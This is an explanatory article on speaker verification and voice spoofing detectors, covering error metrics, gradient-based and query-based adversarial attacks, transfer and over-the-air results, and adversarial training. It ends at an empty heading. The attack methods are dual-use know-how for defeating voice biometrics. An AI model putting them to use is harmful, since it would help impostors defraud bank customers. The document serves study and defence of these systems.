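# Adversarial training for speaker verification and voice anti-spoofing

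## How do speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors work, and how are their errors counted?

Banks and call centres use voice authentication to check callers, and phones and smart speakers use it to recognise their owners. A system that has to withstand impersonation usually contains two models. A speaker verifier (ASV, for automatic speaker verification) compares a recording with earlier samples of the person the speaker claims to be. A spoofing detector (called a countermeasure or CM in most papers, and presentation attack detection or PAD in some) classifies the speech as bona fide or spoofed, whoever is speaking. Bona fide speech comes from a live human, while spoofed speech comes from a text-to-speech program, voice-conversion software that makes one person sound like another, or a loudspeaker replaying a recording.

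Speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors are normally neural networks. A small, deliberately computed change to a neural network's input can flip its output, and the change is often too faint for a listener to notice. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by adding such altered recordings to the training data. How well it can work depends on what each model computes from the audio.

### One login attempt

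Suppose Ana enrols with her bank by reading a few sentences over the phone. The bank's system turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that characterises the voice, and stores the average. When a caller later claims to be Ana, the system computes an embedding from the new call, scores how closely it matches the stored one, and accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold.

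For years the usual embedding was the x-vector. To compute it, software slices the speech into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart, and reduces each window to a few dozen numbers that summarise its spectrum. A time-delay neural network, a convolutional network running along the time axis, combines neighbouring windows into richer features. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the whole recording, which gives a vector of fixed size whatever the recording's length, and a further layer compresses that vector into the embedding. Engineers usually train the network on a different task from the one it will perform in use, identifying which of several thousand speakers produced a clip. They then discard the output layer and keep the layer that produces the embedding.

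Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, refined this design. They let the pooling layer weight some windows more than others, separately for each feature, reasoning that a speaker's vowels and consonants carry identity at different moments. They also added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each feature over the recording and use the result to strengthen or weaken features. Removing these blocks raised the smaller network's error rate from 1.01% to 1.27%, the largest increase from any removal they tried. The larger network was trained on 5,994 speakers and produces an embedding of 192 numbers. Its equal error rate (explained below) on VoxCeleb1, a test set of celebrity interviews, was 0.87%, compared with 1.26% for a bigger x-vector network. Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) still used ECAPA-TDNN as their verifier in *ELEAT-SAGA*.

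Two ways of scoring a pair of embeddings are common. Cosine scoring measures the angle between them:

$$s(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

A cosine score of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. The alternative is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a small statistical model that splits each embedding into a part due to the speaker and a part due to the session, such as the phone or the room. Its score is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the two embeddings are if they share a speaker than if they do not. PLDA was once essential, but newer networks separate speakers well enough that cosine scoring often does as well or better. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back-ends Selection for Deep Speaker Embeddings* that cosine scoring suits speech that resembles the training data and PLDA suits speech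 that does not.

### Two errors and one threshold

The verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when it accepts an impostor as Ana, and a false rejection, or miss, is when it rejects Ana. Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

An example with invented scores shows the trade-off. Ten calls come from Ana, with cosine scores of 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.35, the last from a day when she had a cold. Ten come from people who claim to be Ana but don't try to sound like her, with scores of 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.31, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.05.

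| Threshold | Ana's calls rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.45, both error rates are 10%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10%. A perfect system has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%. Researchers compute the EER of a spoofing detector in the same way, with bona fide speech replacing Ana's and spoofed speech replacing the impostors'.

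The EER takes no view on which mistake is worse. That makes it handy for comparing systems and a poor guide to running one, because a bank usually cares more about one error than the other. Researchers also find the EER threshold after the fact, from the test labels, whereas a bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the textbook rule for a score that is a log-likelihood ratio. The system should accept the claim if

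$$\log\frac{p(X\mid \text{target})}{p(X\mid \text{non-target})} \;>\; \log\frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $X$ is the recording, $C_{\text{fa}}$ and $C_{\text{miss}}$ are the costs of a false acceptance and a miss, and $\pi$ is the prior probability that the caller is genuine. If 99 callers in 100 are genuine and one successful fraud costs as much as 100 rejected customers, the two terms on the right nearly cancel and the threshold is about zero. If a fraud costs 10,000 times as much as a rejection, the threshold rises to about 4.6. Cosine scores are not likelihood ratios, so engineers first calibrate them, for example by fitting a linear rescaling to labelled trials.

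### The spoofing detector

None of this protects Ana against a copy of her own voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) tested a verifier that used x-vectors and PLDA scoring. The verifier's EER was 2.48% when the impostors were other people. With spoofed recordings instead, it ranged from 3.92% for a voice-conversion system to 64.52% for a text-to-speech system that joins snippets of the target's real recordings. An EER above 50% means that the fakes tended to score higher than the real person.

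Part of the cause is that a good verifier should accept Ana whether she calls from her kitchen or from a train, so training pushes the embedding to suppress everything that the microphone, the room and the phone line add to the signal. A replayed recording leaves almost no other trace. Wang and colleagues plotted the x-vectors of replayed and bona fide speech and found that the two sets overlapped completely, which they gave as a reason to build the detector as an independent model on features that keep the channel information.

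A detector's score should be high for bona fide speech and low for spoofed speech. The simple baselines released with the 2019 data used two Gaussian mixture models, one for the spectral features of bona fide speech and one for those of spoofed speech, and scored speech by the log ratio of the two likelihoods. Convolutional networks then replaced them, treating the spectrogram (a map of sound energy by time and frequency) as an image. LCNN, a light convolutional network, compares pairs of feature maps and keeps the larger value at each point, which filters out weak responses and keeps the network small. SENet is a residual network with the squeeze-and-excitation blocks that ECAPA-TDNN also uses.

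RawNet2 applies a bank of band-pass filters directly to the waveform instead of computing a spectrogram, and residual layers then extract features from the filter outputs. AASIST keeps this front end and adds graph attention, which treats frequency regions and stretches of time as nodes in a graph and learns how strongly each node should influence the others. A perturbation computed against either model is already a change to the waveform, whereas an attacker who computes one on a spectrogram must still find a waveform that produces it.

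Most recent detectors start from a self-supervised front end, a large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual relative XLS-R. Pre-training hides stretches of unlabelled speech and has the model identify what belongs there. Developers then add a small classifier and usually fine-tune the two together. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites a detector for partly faked recordings that improved by 58% in relative terms when wav2vec 2.0 features replaced conventional ones. It also notes the heavy computation involved, as one winning entry in a 2022 challenge fine-tuned a model with two billion parameters.

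When they are not under adversarial attack, the detectors' main weakness is that they generalize poorly to new data sets, and larger models have not fixed this. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, trained an AASIST classifier on XLS-R features and tested it on nine English data sets outside its training corpus. Its EER was 5.29% on one and 38.67% on another, CodecFake.

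### Putting the two models together

A call can come from the target speaker, a human impostor or a spoof, and a system that combines a speaker verifier with a spoofing detector (SASV, for spoofing-robust speaker verification) should accept only the target speaker. In a cascade, each model applies its own threshold, and the system accepts the call only if both models accept it. In score fusion, the system merges the two scores into one and applies a single threshold. Some designs feed both models' embeddings into a joint classifier.

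The method of fusion matters for security. Say that a cloned voice gets +6 from the verifier, a strong match, and −4 from the detector, a clear sign of a fake, with both scores calibrated as log-likelihood ratios. Their sum is +2, and at a threshold of zero the clone gets in: the excellent match has paid for the failed authenticity check. Kurnaz and colleagues describe a non-linear rule that follows from the theory of optimal decisions,

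$$s=-\log\left[(1-\rho)\,e^{-\ell_{\text{ASV}}}+\rho\,e^{-\ell_{\text{CM}}}\right]$$

where $\ell_{\text{ASV}}$ and $\ell_{\text{CM}}$ are the two scores and $\rho$ sets how much weight spoofs get relative to human impostors. With $\rho$ at one half the clone scores about −3.3 and the system rejects it, because the rule stays close to the lower of the two scores. On data from ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the field's main challenge, Kurnaz and colleagues found that non-linear fusion consistently beat linear fusion.

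Three kinds of caller also complicate the error count. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, compare the measures in use. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) counts rejected target speakers, accepted human impostors and accepted spoofs, each weighted by a cost and a prior probability, but it applies only to a cascade with a separate score from each model. The SASV-EER needs only one score and is the point at which the rate of rejected targets equals the rate of accepted impostors and spoofs pooled together. That pooling makes it depend on the make-up of the test set: a system that accepts 1% of impostors and 20% of spoofs has a pooled rate of 2.9% if a tenth of the negatives are spoofs and 10.5% if half are. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) counts the same three errors as the t-DCF but works on any system with a single output score:

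$$\text{a-DCF}(t)=w_1\,R(t)+w_2\,A_{\text{human}}(t)+w_3\,A_{\text{spoof}}(t)$$

Here $R$ is the share of target speakers that the system rejects at threshold $t$, while $A_{\text{human}}$ and $A_{\text{spoof}}$ are the shares of human impostors and of spoofs that it accepts. Each weight $w$ is the cost of that error times the prior probability of that kind of caller. The evaluator sets the priors from assumptions about the application, so they do not depend on the mix of recordings in the test set. Shim and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the SASV-EER. If researchers must report EERs, they recommend reporting both the SV-EER (targets against human impostors) and the SPF-EER (targets against spoofs). ASVspoof 5 adopted a-DCF as the primary metric of one of its two main tracks, according to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024).

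Many published results still use the older measure, SASV-EER, which does not fit every design. Among the SASV 2022 challenge baselines summarised by Asali and colleagues, mapping the detector's output into the range 0 to 1 and adding it to the speaker score gave a SASV-EER of 1.71%, while a neural network that took the embeddings as input gave 6.73%. The cascade has no SASV-EER because a call that the detector rejects never receives a speaker score.

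### The ASVspoof challenges

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in which the organisers release labelled speech, withhold the details of the test attacks and rank the detectors that research groups submit. The 2015 edition covered synthetic and converted speech, the 2017 edition covered replay, and the 2019 edition covered all three. In 2021 the organisers sent speech through telephone networks and added a task on compressed deepfake audio. Since 2019 they have distinguished two scenarios. In logical access, the caller is remote, as in telephone banking, and the attacker feeds a synthetic or converted voice straight into the line, so no loudspeaker or room distorts it. In physical access, the microphone belongs to the system, as at a warehouse door, and the attacker plays a recording into it.

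Several features help explain why the 2019 logical access set became the standard test bed. It is public, and it includes trials for the speaker verifier as well as the detector, which allowed the SASV 2022 challenge to reuse it for combined systems. Its evaluation part holds 7,355 bona fide and 63,882 spoofed recordings. Of the 13 methods used to generate the spoofs, 11 do not occur in the training data, so a detector cannot do well merely by memorising known synthesisers. The set also suits attack research, because when an attacker delivers the signal digitally, a computed perturbation reaches the model intact.

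The set is limited to English sentences that 107 people read in a nearly echo-free studio, and to spoofing systems from 2019 or earlier. Dao and colleagues, citing earlier work, also note that its bona fide recordings begin with a stretch of silence that the spoofed ones lack. A detector can get a low EER on this set by measuring the silence, which would not help it with real callers.

### Crafted audio and cloned voices

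Besides spoofing, these systems can be attacked with adversarial examples. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a recording $x$, computed so that the model gives the wrong answer for $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ usually limits how much each waveform sample can change. If audio is scaled to run from −1 to 1, for example, a budget of 0.002 lets each sample shift by at most 0.2% of full scale. Some researchers limit the change to each cell of a spectrogram instead, and budgets in the two units can't be compared directly.

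Threat models differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how the output responds to each sample of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, or nothing. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) instead calls access to scores "grey-box" and keeps "black-box" for an attacker who sees only accept-or-reject decisions. An attacker who lacks access to the model can use a transfer attack, which builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and sends it to the real one in the hope that both make the same mistake. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows. Worst-case robustness means performance against the strongest attack that the budget allows. Without a mathematical guarantee, researchers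 can only estimate it from the attacks they have tried.

A cloned voice is a spoof, but it is not by itself an adversarial example. Cloning software is designed to produce audio that sounds like Ana, and its output would be the same whichever verifier the bank used. If the verifier accepts the clone, it has in a sense worked correctly, since the voice does resemble hers, and the error is the detector's. An adversarial example need not sound any more like Ana than the recording it started from, because its effect depends on the particular function that the network computes. That effect may disappear against another network or when the audio is played through a loudspeaker.

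Spoofing and adversarial attacks are not always easy to separate. Researchers built one of the 2019 voice-conversion systems to raise a verifier's false acceptances, so it targeted a verifier as an adversarial attack does, but it rebuilt the whole signal and set no limit on how much it changed. An attacker can also combine the methods by cloning a voice to get past the verifier and then perturbing the clone to get past the detector, which Kamel and colleagues call adversarial spoofing. Wu and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a separate class from replay and synthetic speech, while Kurnaz and colleagues list them among the spoofing attacks.

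### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In the sense that concerns crafted audio, adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Formally, the model's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The adversary in adversarial training is a simulated attacker who tampers with the audio. The inner step searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss $L$ on recording $x$ with correct label $y$, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed recording.

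Speech researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean domain-adversarial training, where the adversary is a second classifier inside the network and nobody tampers with the input. This classifier tries to predict something irrelevant from the model's features, such as the language or the recording channel. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the classifier leaves the features unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back, so the model learns features that make the irrelevant fact harder to predict. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists "adversarial training" as a keyword in this sense. It uses the technique to remove traces of added noise, music and background speech from speaker embeddings, and the EER on a hard VoxCeleb test fell from 2.79% to 2.74%. A search for defences against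 crafted audio will turn up this paper, which has "robust" in its title, but it contains no attack.

In 2026, Dao and colleagues found that the spoofed recordings in the ASVspoof 5 training data contain different sentences from the bona fide ones, so a detector can learn to separate them by their wording. They first trained a teacher network to recognise about 10,300 phrases from a separate corpus. They then gave the detector a side branch trained to reproduce the teacher's embeddings, and put a gradient reversal layer in front of the branch to remove wording from the detector's features. Reversal can also remove useful cues entangled with the wording, so they limited how much information the branch could carry. Over nine other data sets, pooled under a single threshold, the EER fell from 13.67% to 8.72%. On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, their detector did worse than the four leading challenge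 entries, at 5.26% against 3.30% to 4.33%, as one would expect if those entries benefited partly from quirks of that corpus. All nine data sets test ordinary spoofs, so the improvement is evidence about unfamiliar synthesisers and recording conditions, not about resistance to a perturbation computed against the detector.

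## How does crafted audio fool a speaker verifier or a spoofing detector?

Adversarial training computes altered audio with the same methods that attackers use. The standard methods rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of numbers, one per waveform sample, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that sample increased slightly. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the audio to raise the loss.

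### One large step or several small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every sample by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

A toy spoofing detector might multiply four samples by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, add the results and accept the recording as bona fide if the total is above zero. A spoofed recording with samples 0.10, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.08 scores −0.07, so the detector rejects it. An attacker who can change each sample by at most 0.01 raises the samples with positive weights and lowers the others, which gives 0.11, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.07. The score rises to 0.01, so the detector accepts the recording.

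The score moved by 0.08, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the length of the recording. Four seconds at 16,000 samples a second contain 64,000 samples, and if every weight had an absolute value of 2, a budget of 0.00001 would move the score by 1.28. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.005, because most of its effects on the score cancel out. This is why a speech model can work well in background noise and still fail on a much fainter perturbation computed to change its score.

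A real network isn't a weighted sum, and its gradient changes as the audio changes, so a single large step can overshoot. Suppose that the loss depends on a shift $\delta$ in one sample as $2\delta-30\delta^2$. The slope at zero is positive, so with a budget of 0.1 FGSM moves the sample by +0.1, where the loss is −0.1. That is lower than at the start, and the attack has made the recording easier to classify. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

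$$x_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_k}L(f_\theta(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

With steps of 0.02, the sample in the example moves to 0.02 and then to 0.04, where the slope turns negative. It then alternates between those two values, with a loss of about 0.03. The clip operation pulls back any sample that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points inside the budget and keep the result with the highest loss. Ten steps with five restarts take 50 gradient computations, while FGSM takes one. Speech researchers often call the version without a random start the basic iterative method (BIM).

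Against a speaker verifier, the natural target is the similarity score. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, write the attack as

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; k\,S\big(e(x_{\text{enrol}}),\,e(x_{\text{test}}+\delta)\big)$$

where $e$ produces the embedding and $S$ scores the pair. The factor $k$ is 1 when the speakers differ, so that the attack raises an impostor's score, and −1 when they are the same person, so that it lowers a rightful customer's score. The attacker leaves the enrolment recording alone and changes only the new call. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the enrolment recording. Someone attacking Ana's bank would more likely have other recordings of her voice.

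### Perturbing a spectrogram

Much of the early work perturbed spectral features instead of waveform samples. The gradient then has one value for each cell of the spectrogram, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each cell. The feature is often the logarithm of the power in each cell. With a natural logarithm, $\varepsilon = 1$ lets the attacker multiply or divide that power by up to 2.7, and $\varepsilon = 5$ by up to 148.

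Some of the perturbation disappears when the attacker turns the features back into a waveform, partly because neighbouring windows overlap. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used windows of 1,724 samples (about 108 milliseconds) spaced 8 milliseconds apart, so about 13 windows cover any given moment. An attacker working on the features can raise the value at one frequency in one window and lower it in the next, but no waveform can do both to any great extent, because the two windows share more than nine-tenths of their samples. Many of the planned changes therefore partly average out in the spectrogram that the target model computes from the rebuilt waveform.

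The features also discard information. A power spectrum has no phase, the timing of each frequency's oscillation, so an attacker who perturbs it has to reuse the original recording's phase or estimate it to rebuild the audio. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise each window in a couple of dozen numbers, omit much more, so many different sounds share the same coefficients. An attacker who computes the perturbation directly on the waveform avoids these losses, because feature extraction is differentiable and gradients can pass back through it to the samples.

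### From white-box attacks to queries on speaker verifiers

In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (2018), Kreuk, Adi and colleagues believed they were the first to apply FGSM to a speaker verifier. Their verifier was a recurrent network that produced embeddings and converted the cosine score into a probability. They trained versions on two small English data sets, YOHO and NTIMIT, with either MFCCs or a mel spectrogram (a spectrogram with frequency bands spaced to suit human hearing) as input. When they fed perturbed MFCCs directly into the YOHO model, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 25.75% and its false acceptance rate rose from 4.88% to 94.63%. Kreuk and colleagues attributed the verifier's weak baseline performance to limited training data, since YOHO has about 16 hours of speech.

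They also rebuilt waveforms from perturbed mel spectrograms and played them to a model trained on MFCCs. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62.25%, and false acceptances rose from 16% to 46%. The attack was weaker, but the experiment both added the rebuilding step and changed the model under attack, so it can't isolate the effect of rebuilding. A third test, in which the two models also had different training data, gave a similar rise in false acceptances, from 12% to 46%.

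The verifiers that banks used at the time relied on i-vectors, an older kind of embedding. A mixture of Gaussian distributions, rather than a neural network, models average speech, and the i-vector summarises in a few hundred numbers how a recording differs from it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* that these systems are vulnerable too, since the i-vector and its PLDA score are also differentiable. In a white-box attack on VoxCeleb1, FGSM with a budget of 1 raised the false acceptance rate of an MFCC system from 7.20% to 96.87%, but with a budget of 5 the rate was only 18.14%. Li and colleagues suggest that an oversized perturbation acts as ordinary noise, which makes the verifier reject both impostors and the real speaker. The system's EER accordingly settled near 50%. The overshoot in the toy loss above is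 a simple version of this failure.

How well the i-vector attacks worked against an x-vector verifier depended heavily on how large the perturbation could be and on whether it had to be converted to audio.

| Attack on the x-vector verifier (EER, %) | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs fed directly | 6.62 | 14.06 | 57.43 | 74.32 |
| Log power spectrum, rebuilt as audio | 6.62 | 9.49 | 25.47 | 37.51 |

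Here too the two rows differ in more than the rebuilding, because the substitute model in the lower row used different features from the target. The lower row at a budget of 1 matters most for a real attacker, because that is the only budget at which Li and colleagues tested whether listeners could hear the change. At that budget the attack raised the x-vector system's EER by less than three points. The stronger transfer results came at budgets they did not test for audibility, and they concede that at a budget of 20 people can hear some noise, though the speaker still sounds the same.

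Transfer attacks need no contact with the target, whereas *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can query the target and read its score but knows nothing else about it. To estimate the gradient, the attack adds a different small random noise to each of 50 copies of the recording, submits the copies, and averages the noises, weighting each by the loss it produced. BIM then uses this estimate in place of the true gradient. A verifier also has a threshold that the attacker can't see, so the method first estimates it by raising the score of a rejected recording until the system accepts it.

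With a waveform budget of 0.002, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against both an i-vector verifier and an older Gaussian-mixture verifier. Against the i-vector system it took 84 rounds on average, or about 4,200 queries. It needed 31 rounds when the impostor and target were the same sex and 135 when they were not. The sample was small, with 100 recordings per task and five target speakers. A service that limits attempts or withholds its scores would also block the attack in this form.

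For systems that hide their scores, Chen and colleagues used transfer attacks and raised the perturbation limit to 0.05. Perturbations computed on one i-vector system always fooled five others that differed from it in a single design parameter. They fooled an x-vector system 40% of the time and the Gaussian-mixture system 5% of the time. Against Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service, perturbations computed on a substitute system succeeded in 26% of attempts. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten.

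Attacks are harder still to deliver through a loudspeaker or a phone line. Chen and colleagues played their louder examples across a room and got 100% success at one metre, 40% at four metres and 10% at eight. Kamel and colleagues conclude from literature up to March 2026 that perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played over the air. However, Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, list a white-box attack on an x-vector system whose success rate rose from 1.33% to 90.19% when the perturbation was computed to allow for the room's echo. Telephone networks strip out much of a perturbation, according to *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), but attacks sent over a phone line still got through combined systems up to 37.2% of the time, compared with 5.79% for spoofs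 without a perturbation.

Das and colleagues warn that these studies can't be compared with one another because they use different attacks, data sets and metrics. They also ask why an attacker who already has full access to a system would bother to craft audio for it. For the defender, a white-box attack is a stress test that comes closer to the worst case than a transfer attack does, but it doesn't estimate how often fraud would succeed.

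### Liu and colleagues' attack on spoofing detectors

Liu and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on spoofing detectors. They modelled three detectors on successful entries to the ASVspoof 2019 challenge and trained them on its logical access set. The largest, LCNN-big, had 10 million parameters. LCNN-small and SENet12 had about half a million each, so the two designs could be compared at similar size. All three took as input the log power spectrum of roughly the first five seconds of a recording.

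The researchers computed perturbations with FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.1, 1 and 5 per spectrogram cell. They ran PGD with five random restarts and set its step size so that the steps added up to the budget. They then rebuilt each recording with its original phase and ran it through the detector. The table gives the EERs in per cent.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
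|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| LCNN-small | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 73.6 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

PGD beat FGSM in every case, and the gap was much wider at budgets of 1 and 5 than at 0.1. The largest network was the most robust at the smallest budget, but PGD at a budget of 5 damaged it more than the other two networks. The results also show that a feature attack can still work after the audio is rebuilt, when the attacker knows the model and the budget is large.

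An EER of 93.1% is worse than the 50% that guessing gives because the attack makes most spoofs score higher than most bona fide recordings. Suppose that after an attack four bona fide recordings score 2, −1, −2 and −3, and four spoofs score 3, 2.5, 1 and −2.5. At a threshold of zero, the detector rejects three of the four bona fide recordings and accepts three of the four spoofs, so both error rates are 75% and so is the EER. Reversing the detector's decisions would make 75% of them correct, but this is no use as a defence, because the attacker could leave the spoofs unperturbed and the reversed detector would then accept nearly all of them.

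The figure also depends on which recordings the attacker perturbs. Liu and colleagues maximise the detector's loss whatever the label, which lowers the scores of bona fide speech, but a fraudster has no reason to do that. When researchers perturb both classes, the EER measures how much an attack can reduce the detector's ability to separate bona fide from spoofed speech, but a bank would want to know what share of perturbed spoofs gets past the threshold it has already set.

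For the black-box test, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on one detector and tried them on the other two. The attacks transferred in every pairing, and PGD usually did more damage than FGSM. Perturbations computed on LCNN-big hurt the two small models more than perturbations from those models hurt LCNN-big. The LCNN-big perturbations also hurt LCNN-small, which shares LCNN-big's architecture, more than they hurt SENet12. However, all three detectors had the same training data and input features, and an outsider attacking a real service would have neither advantage.

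### How audible is the perturbation?

The budget is a stand-in for what a listener would notice. The simplest direct measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original recording, $P_x$, with that of the perturbation, $P_\delta$:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}\ \text{dB}$$

Chen and colleagues' direct attack had an SNR of about 31 dB, so the perturbation carried roughly a thousandth of the speech's power. The Azure identification attack had an SNR of 6.8 dB, so its perturbation carried about a fifth. Both SNRs are averages over a whole recording, but loud vowels mask noise that would be obvious in a pause. If the pauses are 40 dB quieter than the speech, a steady perturbation 31 dB below the speech is 9 dB louder than the background in those pauses.

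Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), a standard algorithm, is meant to account for this. It uses a model of hearing to compare a degraded recording with the clean one, and its score approximates a listener's rating, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (no noticeable loss). Telephone engineers designed it for distortions caused by codecs and networks. A computed perturbation is a different kind of distortion, so a good PESQ score is weaker evidence than a listening test.

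Listening tests usually use the ABX or XAB format. Listeners hear an original recording, a perturbed version, and a copy of one of the two, and must say which one was copied. Guessing gives 50%. Kreuk and colleagues' listeners scored 54%, Li and colleagues' 51.5%, and Liu and colleagues' 48.4% on examples made with PGD at a budget of 5. The last score is surprising because that budget nominally allows such large changes in power. Averaging across overlapping windows probably explains part of it. Liu and colleagues' test had five listeners and 50 pairs. If everyone judged every pair, guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 19 tests out of 20, so a small ability to hear the difference could have gone undetected.

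In their listening test, Kreuk and colleagues compared the perturbed audio with an original that they had also converted to a spectrogram and back, so both clips contained any damage from the conversion. The test shows that listeners could not hear the perturbation on top of that damage, but it does not show that the perturbed audio sounded like the original recording.

Chen and colleagues asked a larger group, recruited online, whether single clips sounded noisy. Listeners heard noise in 10.7% of ordinary recordings, 20.2% of weak adversarial clips, which stopped working when played in a room, and 84.8% of strong ones, which still worked. In a second task, 54.6% thought that a perturbed clip and a normal clip of one person came from the same speaker, compared with 53.7% for two normal clips. Listeners did so poorly even on the normal clips that the task was too hard to reveal much.

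Inaudibility also matters less in some settings than the literature suggests. If no employee listens to Ana's login, an impostor can add as much noise as the system will accept. Researchers still need a fixed limit on the noise to measure a defence, because without one an attacker could replace the whole recording.

### What newer detectors have changed

Later work confirms the white-box result on a wider set of detectors. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested twelve detectors on five data sets. Six of them took the raw waveform, and their average EER rose from 30% without an attack to 62% under FGSM and 87% under PGD. These detectors already performed poorly on some of the data without an attack, so there was less accuracy for the attacks to remove. Uddin and colleagues report that the perturbed audio stayed very close to the original,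 but they measured this at the smallest budgets, 0.001 for FGSM and 0.003 for PGD, and their attacks used budgets up to 0.2 and 0.06. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of full scale and would be plainly audible in most recordings.

Self-supervised front ends have complicated transfer attacks. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports attacks on detectors of fake singing built on wav2vec, WavLM, HuBERT and UniSpeech models. In one comparison, PGD succeeded 71% of the time against a detector based on the smaller WavLM model but only 20% against one of the wav2vec detectors. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the success rate against both of those detectors but lowered it from 67% to 29% against a detector based on the larger WavLM model. One failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence that such a detector is safe. The paper's own attack works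 on the internal layers of the pre-trained models. Many detectors start from the same downloadable models, so an attacker may obtain much of a target's network without access to the target.

These detectors can also fail without any computed perturbation. In *From Scores to Evidence* (2026), a detector built on a frozen WavLM model reached an EER of 70.96% after a filter removed the low frequencies. An EER above 50% is therefore not enough to show that a gradient attack took place.

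The weakness of attacks that rebuild audio from perturbed features may be shrinking too. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack on speech recognition systems, which transcribe words. It perturbs speech features, then uses a program called a vocoder to generate audio from them. The attack kept working against defences that sharply weakened several waveform attacks, and listeners could not tell the perturbed speech from its unperturbed counterpart in 86% of pairs. It is still unclear whether the attack would work against speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors, because a vocoder leaves traces of synthesis that spoofing detectors are trained to find.

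Spoofs without added perturbation can also transfer between detectors. *FoeGlass* (2026) describes a search for synthetic speech that a given detector misses. The samples it found usually fooled other detectors more often than speech generated without the search. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 did better than the rest against one synthesiser, VITS, because their training data included its output.

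## What does adversarial training do for a speaker recognition model?

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to answer correctly despite them. Most published experiments on speaker models test it on identification, in which a network picks the speaker from a fixed list of people it heard in training. Identification is easy to study because each recording has one correct answer. A bank needs verification, which has to work for customers the network has never heard, so the results below do not apply directly to Ana's login.

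### One training step

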